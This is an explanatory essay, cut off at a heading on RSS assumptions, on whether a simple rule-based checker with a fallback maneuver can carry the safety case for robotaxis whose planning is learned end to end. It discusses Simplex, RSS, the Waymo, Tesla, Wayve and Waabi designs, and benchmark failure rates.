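# Fallback-Based Safety Arguments for Robotaxis with End-to-End Learned Planning

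## Robotaxi safety cases and the fallback argument

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver. To argue that such a car is safe enough for public roads, developers have long relied partly on dividing the work between two systems in the car. Complicated software plans where the car will go, and a simpler layer checks each plan and brings the car to a safe state when a plan is bad. If the simpler layer is sound, mistakes in the complicated software need not end in a crash.

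Planning is now moving into large neural networks that learn their behavior from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some developers train these networks end to end, so the error signal in training passes through the whole chain from sensor data to planned motion. Such a network can have millions or billions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from these weights what the car will do in a situation it has not met. This makes it unclear whether the safety argument can still rest on the simpler layer or will depend mainly on crash statistics and simulation. The question already matters in practice because Waymo trains its driving software end to end and keeps a separate validation layer beside it.

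### From sensor data to motion

The traditional design is a modular stack, in which separate components handle perception, prediction, planning and control and pass results to one another through defined interfaces. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical version. As a car approaches a pedestrian who is about to step off the curb, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) deliver raw readings. Perception software turns these into a list of objects, including the pedestrian, with their positions and speeds, and also locates the car itself. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A behavior function picks a maneuver, such as staying in the lane or changing to the left, and a trajectory function computes a path that avoids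 the obstacles and that the car can physically follow. Control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

A trajectory here is a planned path with a speed or time attached to each point. The planner is whatever software proposes it.

The interfaces matter for safety because a separate program can inspect the data that passes through them. Perception gives the planner an explicit description of the road layout, traffic signals and other road users. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this description the local model and distinguishes it from the domain model, which covers how such things behave (braking, tire friction, human reaction time). The planner uses both models to choose a trajectory. A second program can use them to check that trajectory, for example by computing whether the car would collide with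 a pedestrian on the object list. A pure end-to-end system is a single network from sensor data to trajectory, with no inspectable intermediate output that the system relies on, so the second program has much less information for its check.

Törngren and colleagues also sort what can go wrong into four categories: random hardware failures, systematic faults in software or hardware (such as bugs), careless actions by other drivers, and performance limits. A detector hits a performance limit when, for example, it misses a person in certain conditions although every part works as built. Performance limits are always present to some degree, but they are hard to find in advance because they show up only in particular situations. They are also the natural way for a learned planner to fail. The computer works and the program runs exactly as its developers built it, but the trajectory is bad.

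### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a robotaxi, that environment is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. Safety cases are older than driverless cars. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compares the practice with how engineers come to trust a new skyscraper. Each building is unique and nondestructive tests reveal little, so their confidence comes from analyzing the design under the forces they expect. A British government standard requires safety cases for critical systems such as nuclear power plants. The first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on June 24, 2026, also takes a safety-case approach, according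 to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general form, which they call an assurance case. Claims state properties of the system or its environment. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument links them in a hierarchy, where each parent claim follows from the claims or evidence beneath it, up to one significant claim at the top. A robotaxi's top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe carrying passengers within a given city. One claim below it would be that the car does not hit pedestrians, supported by claims about how far away the car can detect a pedestrian at night, how much room the planner leaves, and how hard the car can brake on wet roads.

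Every link in the argument needs its own justification, and different links need different kinds. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but they cannot prove this way that a wet road offers a certain grip, so they rely on tests and expert inspection. A learned planner is hard to justify by either method, because verification tools do not handle such large networks well and good behavior on the training examples does not guarantee good behavior on similar ones.

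One solution is to design the system so that the top claim does not depend on the awkward link. Jackson and colleagues use the idea of a trusted base, the part of a system on which its critical properties depend. Anything outside the trusted base can fail without compromising safety. In encrypted messaging, for example, if the programs that encrypt and decrypt are correct and the keys stay secret, the network cannot expose the messages or alter them undetected, however badly it behaves. The fallback argument is an attempt to put a car's planner outside the trusted base. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the safety case must then justify the claim that a component is outside the trusted base.

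### Three meanings of "fallback"

Engineers use the word "fallback" for several different things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

The most formal usage of "fallback" comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. It treats fallback as the response to a system failure that affects driving, or to the car's leaving its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. A robotaxi is normally a Level 4 system, which does all of the driving within that domain and does not need a human to take over. The system must therefore be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue, and the driving that gets the car there is called the minimal risk maneuver. In the standard's example, a driverless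 car that has a failure in a city center turns on its hazard flashers, steers to the road shoulder, parks and summons help.

Under this definition, the car may stop in its lane, leave the traffic, or return to its depot, depending on the failure and the road. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the condition as basically where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and calls the term ambiguous. If the automated system is too badly damaged to steer to safety, SAE provides for a separate vehicle function, the failure mitigation strategy, to bring the car to a controlled stop on its current path. The terminology is still changing. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), in its latest revision, briefly describes Level 4 as automated driving in which human driving is not needed to mitigate risk.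 An amendment to the United Nations text, which the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs lists, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

A second usage concerns hardware failures, as when a backup computer takes over from a failed one, or a spare braking circuit from a leaking one. This kind of redundancy is essential and fairly well understood, but it does not protect against a bad plan. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) explain in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that copies of the same software on several computers all contain the same design errors, so a vote among them does not catch those errors.

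The most important use of "fallback" here is for the rejection of a bad trajectory. A checker inspects each trajectory that the planner proposes, and if one fails, the car does something else. This can happen when nothing has broken, and it does not have to end the trip. For example, the car might brake for a second and then follow the planner's next proposal. The checker and the substitute action together make up a fallback layer.

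Rejecting a trajectory is therefore a different event from reaching a minimal risk condition, but the first can lead to the second. If the planner recovers at once, a brief correction is enough. If its proposals stay bad, the substitute has to bring the car to a stable stop, so the layer that rejected the first trajectory ends up performing a minimal risk maneuver. SAE's triggers do not fit the start of this sequence well, because a program that is running normally but produces a bad plan inside its operational design domain is not an obvious case of system failure.

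### The doer, the checker and the Simplex architecture

Safety engineers call the basic arrangement doer/checker. A complex component, the doer, performs the task, and a simpler one, the checker, monitors the doer and can block it. Blocking is enough for some machines, because they stand still when they have no output. But Törngren and colleagues note that merely stopping a car can be very risky in the left lane of a highway or in a tunnel, so the car still needs some ability to drive after the checker blocks the doer. Vehicle designs therefore tend to include a further component, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention architectures with three threads named Doer, Checker and Fallback.

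These designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Sha and coworkers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s to upgrade industrial control software without shutting down the plant. Sha and colleagues (1995) describe a factory that never installed a process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had taken the whole process down. Simplex let new software run while a trusted safety controller monitored it, ready to take over if the new software misbehaved. In the demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and inserted whatever bugs they liked, and their changes could improve the pendulum's control but not worsen it.

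Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer can prove that bubble sort, a slow method, is correct, but cannot prove that a faster, more complicated method is. The fast program can still be used safely. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the component checks in one pass whether the items are in order. If they are, the system outputs the list. If they are not, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that the proof would still hold if a human replaced the fast program.

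Checking a steering command is harder than checking a sorted list, because nobody can say that a given command is *the* correct one. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test. The monitor rejects a command only if the command might take the machine outside the region where the simple controller can still keep it stable. Jackson and colleagues describe this with two nested sets of states. The larger set, the safe region, excludes the outcomes to avoid, such as collisions. The smaller set, the recovery region, contains the states from which the simple controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The boundary of the recovery region is the switching line. A car 5 meters behind a truck at highway speed is still in the safe region because it has not hit anything, but no controller could prevent a crash if the truck braked hard, so the switch has to happen earlier.

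The best-known industrial example of a fallback controller is in the Boeing 777. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimized, and a secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft is meant to fly within the range that the 747's laws can handle.

For a car, the complex component is typically a planner that uses machine learning, and the simple one follows a predefined rule that is safe in certain situations; this is how *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) presents the pattern. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, work it out with mathematical proofs. Their rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a method that pairs a condition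 with a response and requires a proof that the response, started while the condition holds, causes no collision. For one car following another, the condition is that the gap exceeds

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the most it might accelerate in that time, $b_{\min}$ is the rate at which it then brakes, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. The third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. For illustration, if both cars are traveling at 15 meters per second, with a half-second response, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s²,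 the required gap is about 28 meters. The planner is unrestricted while the gap is larger than required, and the car brakes when the gap is about to become too small.

Eberhart and colleagues also stack two such layers for the harder task of pulling over. The upper rule guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place without a collision, as long as the surrounding vehicles hold their speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the lower rule takes over. It drops the goal of reaching the stopping place and guarantees only that the car avoids a collision. So the minimal risk maneuver can itself have a fallback, with a weaker guarantee that depends on weaker assumptions.

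### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

Simplex reflects a general attitude toward components that nobody fully understands. Bloomfield and Rushby call this attitude the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective.

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the traditional practice of engineers in fields such as aviation, who try above all to avoid faults. These engineers study a design until they have good reason to believe it has few or no faults, and use testing to support that belief. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a network's behavior by experiment and its inner workings remain opaque. Testing alone cannot provide enough confidence when failures must be extremely rare.

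Engineers who take the dependability perspective place as little trust as possible in the learned component. They treat it as unreliable and surround it with guards, the last of which should be conventional enough for traditional assurance to work. Engineers took much the same approach to bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems. Nuclear plants use a layered version of this approach. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system stops the reactor when safety parameters go out of bounds. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full dependability target, but the limitation system is still useful because it reduces how often the plant needs an expensive emergency shutdown.

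On the trustworthiness perspective, the safety case includes a claim about the learned component itself, supported by careful training and fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. For a car, developers might specify what the network must be able to do, list the hazards, and then assemble training data of enough size, coverage and quality to deal with all of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard these as the ends of a spectrum, and a design's place on it depends on how much "credit" its safety case takes for the good behavior of the learned parts. Many real systems fall in between, because a guard may need machine learning too. The guard can be conventional in their example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, because conventional navigation can check its position and conventional guidance can keep it there. But a guard on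 a city street has to locate pedestrians, which generally requires learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability end, and the fallback argument for robotaxis belongs there, at least in its pure form.

### The argument in four premises

In that form the argument has four premises.

1. Recognition: the checker's rules recognize unsafe plans. Whenever the planner proposes a trajectory that would lead to a collision or another serious hazard within the operational design domain, the trajectory breaks a rule that the checker applies.
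2. Independence: the checker does not fail when the planner does. In particular there is no common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats both, such as a pedestrian whom neither of them detects.
3. Availability: a safe substitute action is available in time. At the moment of rejection the car can still do something safe, and if the planner does not recover, the substitute can bring the car to a minimal risk condition.
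4. Simplicity: the fallback layer is simple enough to verify. Engineers can establish by proof, or by exhaustive testing, that the checker and the substitute work as the other premises require.

Similar conditions appear under other names in the engineering literature. Sha wants proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Törngren and colleagues ask for a supervisor that is deterministic and transparent, shares no common-cause failures with the main system, and always takes over when it should.

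If all four premises hold, the car stays safe however opaque the planner is. The car starts inside the recovery region, where the substitute action is safe. In each planning cycle, the planner proposes a trajectory. If following it until the next check would keep the car inside the recovery region, the checker accepts it, and the next cycle also starts inside that region. If following it would take the car outside, the checker detects this (recognition), even though the planner is in error (independence). The car then carries out the substitute, which keeps it within the safe region from any starting point in the recovery region (availability). In either case the car does not enter an unsafe state, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle. The remaining premise, simplicity, gives grounds for believing that the real checker and the real substitute behave as these steps assume.

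The proof does not depend on how the planner produces its proposal. A random number generator would be as safe as hand-written code or a neural network, although it would rarely get passengers to their destinations. Developers could also retrain or replace the planner without redoing the proof, which is close to the original purpose of Simplex.

The four premises concern only safety, so a checker can satisfy them by rejecting every proposed action, in which case the car never moves. Jackson and colleagues therefore require a monitor to be tolerant as well as sensitive and verifiable. A sensitive monitor keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions, and a tolerant one intervenes only when the proposed action is a risk. Emergency braking when the highway ahead is clear is a failure of tolerance, and it may also be unsafe if traffic is close behind. The checker's rules must be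 strict enough to satisfy the recognition premise but still let the car drive.

The rival, statistical argument is that the cars are acceptably safe, whatever their internal design, if they crash less often than human drivers do in comparable conditions, over enough driving on the road and in simulation.

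## How planning becomes learned, and which checkable outputs remain

A modular stack gives a checker both the proposed trajectory and the list of objects that the car must avoid. Learned planning changes what passes between the components, and some designs have no separate components. The label "end-to-end" covers designs with and without separate components.

### How a network learns to drive

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes two phases of training. The first is imitation. A fleet of cars records sensor data and its human drivers' actions, and the network learns to predict the actions from the data. When a prediction is wrong, the training software uses the error to adjust the network's weights. Nobody writes a rule for how much room to leave a cyclist, because the network can learn this from many examples of drivers passing cyclists.

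The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the network earns rewards for outcomes such as larger safety margins and smoother driving. Much of this training can happen in simulation. Developers add this phase because imitation works poorly in situations that the recordings rarely contain, and a small mistake can lead the car into one. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that once a network strays from what a human driver would have done, its errors can compound until the car leaves its route or crashes.

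Both phases reward good driving without specifying what happens inside the network. This is one reason "end-to-end" has become what Guan and colleagues call an overloaded term. In its narrowest sense, it means a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command. But many influential recent systems also produce object lists, lane maps or forecasts, and researchers still call them end-to-end because all of these parts are trained together to improve the final plan. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov similarly argues, in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that the phrase describes a training strategy, so a system can have separate modules and still be trained end to end.

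### Three designs and what a checker can read

Three designs differ in what a checker can inspect. A pure end-to-end system produces no readable output between the sensor data and the trajectory or control command. A model with structured outputs can use the same training, but it also outputs objects, lanes, traffic-light states and similar items. Some developers, including Nvidia, run an end-to-end model beside a classical stack, a separate modular system with its own perception and planner.

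Suppose a planner proposes six points, half a second and 7 meters apart. From the points alone, a checker can calculate the car's speed, 14 meters per second, and how sharply it would turn or brake, so it can reject a trajectory that the tires could not follow. With a stored map and an accurate position, it can also check whether the points stay on the road. But the same six points could describe a drive down an empty lane or into a pedestrian standing at the fourth point. In a pure end-to-end system, the checker needs its own perception software to distinguish the two. If the network outputs steering and acceleration instead of a trajectory, the checker can verify even less, because a command for the next instant does not determine where the car will be in three seconds.

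With structured outputs, the checker can compare the trajectory's fourth point with the object list and find the pedestrian at that location. This works only if the model that produced the trajectory also put the pedestrian on the list. Some planners use the list directly to plan the trajectory. Other models compute both from the same internal numbers but don't use the list for planning, so the two can disagree.

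A classical stack supplies a second object list, produced by different software, and a second trajectory that the car could follow instead. It requires extra computing and engineering, and the developer has to decide which stack prevails when the two disagree.

| Design | What a checker can read | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pure end-to-end system | Raw sensor data, the car's own motion, and the proposed trajectory or control command | Other road users, lanes and signals, unless the checker has its own perception or map |
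| End-to-end training with structured outputs | All of the above, plus the model's own objects, lanes, signal states and, in some models, forecasts | A second opinion on anything the model failed to detect |
| End-to-end model beside a classical stack | The end-to-end model's trajectory, plus the classical stack's objects, forecasts and alternative trajectory | Anything that both stacks failed to detect |

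### Waymo's Foundation Model

Waymo's cars use the structured-output design, which the company explained in a December 2025 blog post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The Waymo Foundation Model's two encoders turn sensor data into a description of the scene, and its decoder turns this description into predictions and plans.

The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned during training. Engineers cannot read an embedding as they would an object list, but it can hold details that no engineer thought to include. The encoder is built for speed. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gave Understanding AI the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter.

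The other encoder is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data. It is slower and contributes judgments about rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, and the model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around, even though the lanes may be clear.

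Both encoders feed the world decoder. It predicts what other road users will do and produces high-definition maps, trajectories for the car, and signals that help validate those trajectories.

Embeddings are a central interface between these parts, and they make end-to-end training work here. The error signal from a bad trajectory can pass back through them into both encoders, which learn from it what information the decoder needs. Dolgov argues for embeddings on the grounds that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo also keeps compact structured outputs: objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. It uses them in simulation, evaluation and training, and for safety checks while the car is driving, when a separate validation layer verifies the model's trajectories.

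The structured outputs omit some of what a trajectory depends on. In the example of the burning vehicle, a checker that read only the positions of objects and lanes would not flag a trajectory that drove straight past the fire. It could catch that mistake only if it also received the vision-language model's warning in a usable form.

Waymo trains "teacher" models that are too big for real-time driving, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behavior, a process known as distillation. A safety case has to concern the student models, since they drive the car. Waymo says it designed the onboard system to mirror the structure of the Foundation Model, so distillation does not merge everything into one opaque network. Keeping the modules also makes testing easier because, as Understanding AI points out, engineers who know what objects are in a scene can check the sensor fusion encoder's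 output to see whether it detected them all.

### EMMA, a research model

The production system is easy to confuse with EMMA, a research model from Waymo that Hwang, Xu and colleagues presented in *EMMA* (2024). EMMA treats driving as a question for a language model:

$$O_{\text{trajectory}} = \mathcal{G}(T_{\text{intent}}, T_{\text{ego}}, V)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a Gemini model and $V$ is video from cameras around the car. $T_{\text{intent}}$ is a route command such as "turn left", and $T_{\text{ego}}$ is a list of the car's recent positions, written as text. The output is a list of future positions, or waypoints, also written as text in ordinary decimal numbers. Other software converts these waypoints into steering and acceleration. For this basic form of planning, the training data only has to include where the car went, and the model uses no lidar, radar or high-definition map.

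EMMA can also produce structured outputs, but in response to a separate prompt. When prompted to detect every object in 3D, the model outputs each object's position, dimensions, heading and type. It can also write a rationale for its driving, which describes the scene, gives the important objects' coordinates and behavior, and names one of 12 general driving decisions.

A checker could extract the coordinates from this rationale and compare them with the trajectory, but the rationale is weak evidence of how the model produced the trajectory. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between writing the rationale first and writing the trajectory first. They suggest that when time is short, the model could write the trajectory and then stop, which would leave no rationale to check.

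Hwang and colleagues list several obstacles to using EMMA on the road. It cannot combine camera images with lidar or radar, which limits its spatial reasoning. It needs more computing power than conventional models, and testing it realistically requires compute-intensive simulation of sensor data. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single model like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. The production system has a vision-language model much like EMMA, but it also has a sensor fusion encoder that supplies precise positions from lidar and radar.

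### The case against hand-written rules

Tesla went furthest in discarding rules. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of C++ code with a single neural network. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained why in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). The network takes in camera video and other data and outputs the next steering and acceleration, with no explicit perception step in between.

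Elluswamy's main reason for learned planning is that "codifying human values is really difficult". A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard. People prefer something in the middle, and their preference changes with the speed and the situation. In another of his examples, a puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road. The sensible choice is to cross briefly into the empty oncoming lane, but a programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through a puddle and another to entering that lane. A network can learn such trade-offs from human driving. Elluswamy calls them "mini-trolley problems" in an online post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

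He also objects to the interface between perception and planning, because an object list discards information and it is hard to pass along how uncertain each entry is. To illustrate what a network can do without this interface, he showed a car spinning out of control on a highway ahead of a Tesla. The Tesla began braking firmly before the other car had hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane.

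A checker only has to detect when braking is about to come too late, not choose between early and late braking as a planner does. Detecting this depends on distances and speeds, so hand-written checks may remain useful even if hand-written planners do not. The puddle is a harder case, because a strict rule against entering the oncoming lane would reject the better plan. The complaint about interfaces, however, applies directly to checkers, because a checker that works from an object list gets the same reduced description that Elluswamy wanted to remove from the planner.

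A checker could use some of the outputs of Tesla's network. Elluswamy says engineers can prompt it for 3D occupancy, objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, or for a plain-language explanation of its actions. He says these outputs help with interpretation and provide some assurance of safety, but that in the car only the control actions matter and everything else is auxiliary. He does not describe a checker that uses the auxiliary outputs during a drive. Tesla's Daniel Kurek, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, likewise describes control that runs from pixels to actuation. On this evidence, Tesla's system is the closest of the commercial ones to a pure end-to-end design.

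Wayve, a London company that licenses its driving software to carmakers, makes a similar case with more emphasis on scale. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its CEO, Alex Kendall, argues that generalizing matters most because a car meets something new on every trip. Wayve demonstrated its software to journalists on drives in Tokyo four months after its first drive there. A company announcement on the website of the Canadian pension fund OTPP says that Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities without adapting the model to each one. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve plans to put its system in Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network.

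Kendall is skeptical of adding hard constraints to a learned driver. He says that hybrids of a rules-based stack and a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity, though he offers no experiment to support this. He also says that Wayve cannot keep adding data and hope that hallucinations disappear, but needs an architecture that is functionally safe and can support a safety case about the car's behavior. Wayve's own diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of what it does. If this sub-system checks trajectories, Wayve relies less purely on learning than Kendall's remarks suggest.

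When Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks and robotaxis, introduced its system, it called it end-to-end trainable but also modular, with intermediate representations that people can interpret, and denied that it was a black box (Waabi, 2022). Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Autonomous Vehicle International that neither traditional stacks nor black-box AI is suitable for commercial use. She objected that traditional stacks use AI only on small subproblems and that nobody can explain or verify black-box AI. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, an article from the news outlet Axios, groups Waabi with Tesla and Wayve as companies whose networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, but Waabi's own documents do not support that description.

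Waabi's more recent language is closer to that of its rivals. Its website now advertises a single, verifiable end-to-end model. Its safety page, *Redefining safety*, describes an "end-to-end trained system" that is fully interpretable and defaults to minimal-risk maneuvers if a fault occurs. Waabi thus accepts the label "end-to-end" but not the "pure" version, and its design seems to belong with Waymo's. It is less clear how much of the system's output a checker could use. Waabi mostly talks about tracing why the system made a decision, which engineers can do after a drive. A checker needs the relevant outputs within a fraction of a second, in a form that its rules can use.

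### Waymo's objection to pure end-to-end systems

In August 2026, Waymo responded to its rivals with *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. It agrees with them on a good deal. It describes the specialized modules that the industry relied on in its early days as spaghetti that becomes impossible to maintain at scale, and it prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. But it disagrees with putting everything into one network. Waymo argues that it is hard to understand how decisions happen when a single network goes from pixels to steering commands, so a separate validation layer is non-negotiable.

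Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He argued that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot start over after an error.

Waymo published no test results with this claim, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the systems fell, what safety standard Waymo applied, or whether a newer model would meet it. Waymo also has a commercial interest. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators and competitors to adopt favor a company with many years of testing and driving data, and would make it harder for newer rivals to qualify. But Waymo has far more driverless experience than most companies that might judge the question, and it says it has tried the tools it criticizes. Its rivals have an incentive to exaggerate in the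 other direction. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a radically different approach.

### How often learned planners fail outright

Public benchmarks give failure rates, but for research models rather than the companies' own software. In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) studied complete failures rather than average quality. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a planner receives recorded sensor data from a traffic scene and proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. NAVSIM scores the trajectory from 0 to 100 based on collisions, time to collision, comfort, progress and whether the car stays on the drivable area. A trajectory scores zero if it hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area or departs sharply from the intended direction, however well it does on the other measures. Sural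 and Rajkumar call a zero a catastrophic failure.

DriveSafer builds on DiffusionDrive, a planner that starts with noisy versions of a few typical trajectories and removes the noise in two steps. On its own, DiffusionDrive failed catastrophically on 653 of 12,146 test samples, or 5.4%. With DriveSafer added, these failures fell by 48%, to 340 samples, or 2.8%. The average score rose only from 88.1 to 90.3, so the average alone barely shows the drop in catastrophic failures.

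DriveSafer changes both how the planner is trained and how a trajectory is chosen at run time. Training adds penalties for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. At run time, the software takes the planner's preferred trajectory, makes variants with small changes in heading, speed and sideways position, and adds the planner's second and third choices. It scores these candidates against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, then selects the safest. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of the two changes.

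The run-time step works much like a checker with a substitute ready. It needed forecasts of where other road users would go, but DiffusionDrive located them only at the present moment, so Sural and Rajkumar added a small layer to make those forecasts. They also assume the car knows its position on the map to within less than a lane's width.

Most of the improvement came from the map, which cut the cases in which the car left the drivable area from 448 to 154. Subtracting these cases from the totals shows that other catastrophic failures fell only 9%, from 205 to 186. NAVSIM's separate collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. Keeping a car with a learned planner on the road is evidently much easier than stopping it from hitting moving objects.

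NAVSIM concentrates on complex scenes in dense traffic, so a failure rate of one in every 20 four-second scenes cannot be converted into failures per mile. *DiffE2E* (2025) reports a higher average score than DriveSafer on the same benchmark, 92.7 compared with 90.3, but the average does not show how many scenes scored zero.

Another limitation of NAVSIM is that other road users do not react to what the planner does. In real driving, each action changes what the car sees next, and *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) explains that planning errors accumulate as a result. Researchers therefore also run closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car carries out its plans and must then plan from the resulting situation.

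In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned drivers this way in the CARLA driving simulator. They paired familiar situations with altered versions at the same location, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or turning a parked car to an unusual angle. Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar versions. TransFuser++, the best of the seven on the altered routes, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. A rule-based driver with perfect knowledge of the scene stayed above 95%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations.

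A checker could prevent some of these crashes, because the car sometimes detected the obstacle and drove into it anyway. In one case, vehicles blocked the whole road, and TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed. A checker with access to that detection could have rejected the plan with simple arithmetic.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaced only the learned planner in UniAD, a research model that outputs detected objects, forecasts and road masks, with textbook planners that use those outputs. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic camera images, nine of the sixteen textbook planners did better than the learned one. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

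UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of those 182, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the structured outputs contained the information needed to avoid the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look's results do not show whether perception or planning was to blame. At least 17% of the 182 collisions were therefore planning errors, and the share could be much higher. UniAD is a 2023 model, and Look cautions that models with stronger learned planners may behave differently.

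The textbook planner brought no improvement when other cars steered toward it. UniAD's forecasts did not predict the turn, so a planner relying on them had no reason to move out of the way. In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues produced a more extreme failure by blocking the road with a wall, which in most tests carried a full-size picture of a road. Every model's score fell to zero. TransFuser++ had lidar, which can pick up a wall regardless of the picture on it, but the model neither detected the wall nor reacted to it, so a checker relying on its object list would have let the car drive on.

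## Whether rules can recognize an unsafe plan

The recognition premise requires every dangerous trajectory to break a rule that the checker applies. Even with an accurate object list, which TransFuser++ lacked at the painted wall, the checker must work out which trajectories are dangerous, and the simplicity premise requires it to do so by a method that engineers can verify.

### What a rule-based checker computes

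A typical rule-based checker tests physical feasibility, road edges, collisions and following distance.

The checker tests physical feasibility by computing the speed, acceleration and curvature along the trajectory and comparing them with what the car can do. A car that takes a bend with a 20-meter radius at 14 meters per second needs a sideways acceleration of 14²/20, or 9.8 m/s², which is about the most that good tires can deliver on dry pavement. The checker tests whether the car stays on the drivable surface by placing a rectangle the size of the car at each point of the trajectory and comparing it with the road edges on a map.

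To detect collisions, a rule-based checker predicts where other road users will be, represents them and the car as rectangles, and tests whether the car's rectangle overlaps another at the same moment. The timing matters because a car can safely drive through a spot that a pedestrian left two seconds earlier.

However, a single forecast can miss a serious danger. If it predicts that a tailgating car and the car in front will both continue at the same speed, their rectangles never overlap, no matter how small the gap. Checkers therefore also enforce a minimum following distance, which depends on what the front car might do, not just what it is likely to do.

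The tests for feasibility and road edges concern only the car and its fixed surroundings. The tests for collisions and following distance also need assumptions about how other people will behave, which are much harder to justify.

### The RSS distance and its assumptions

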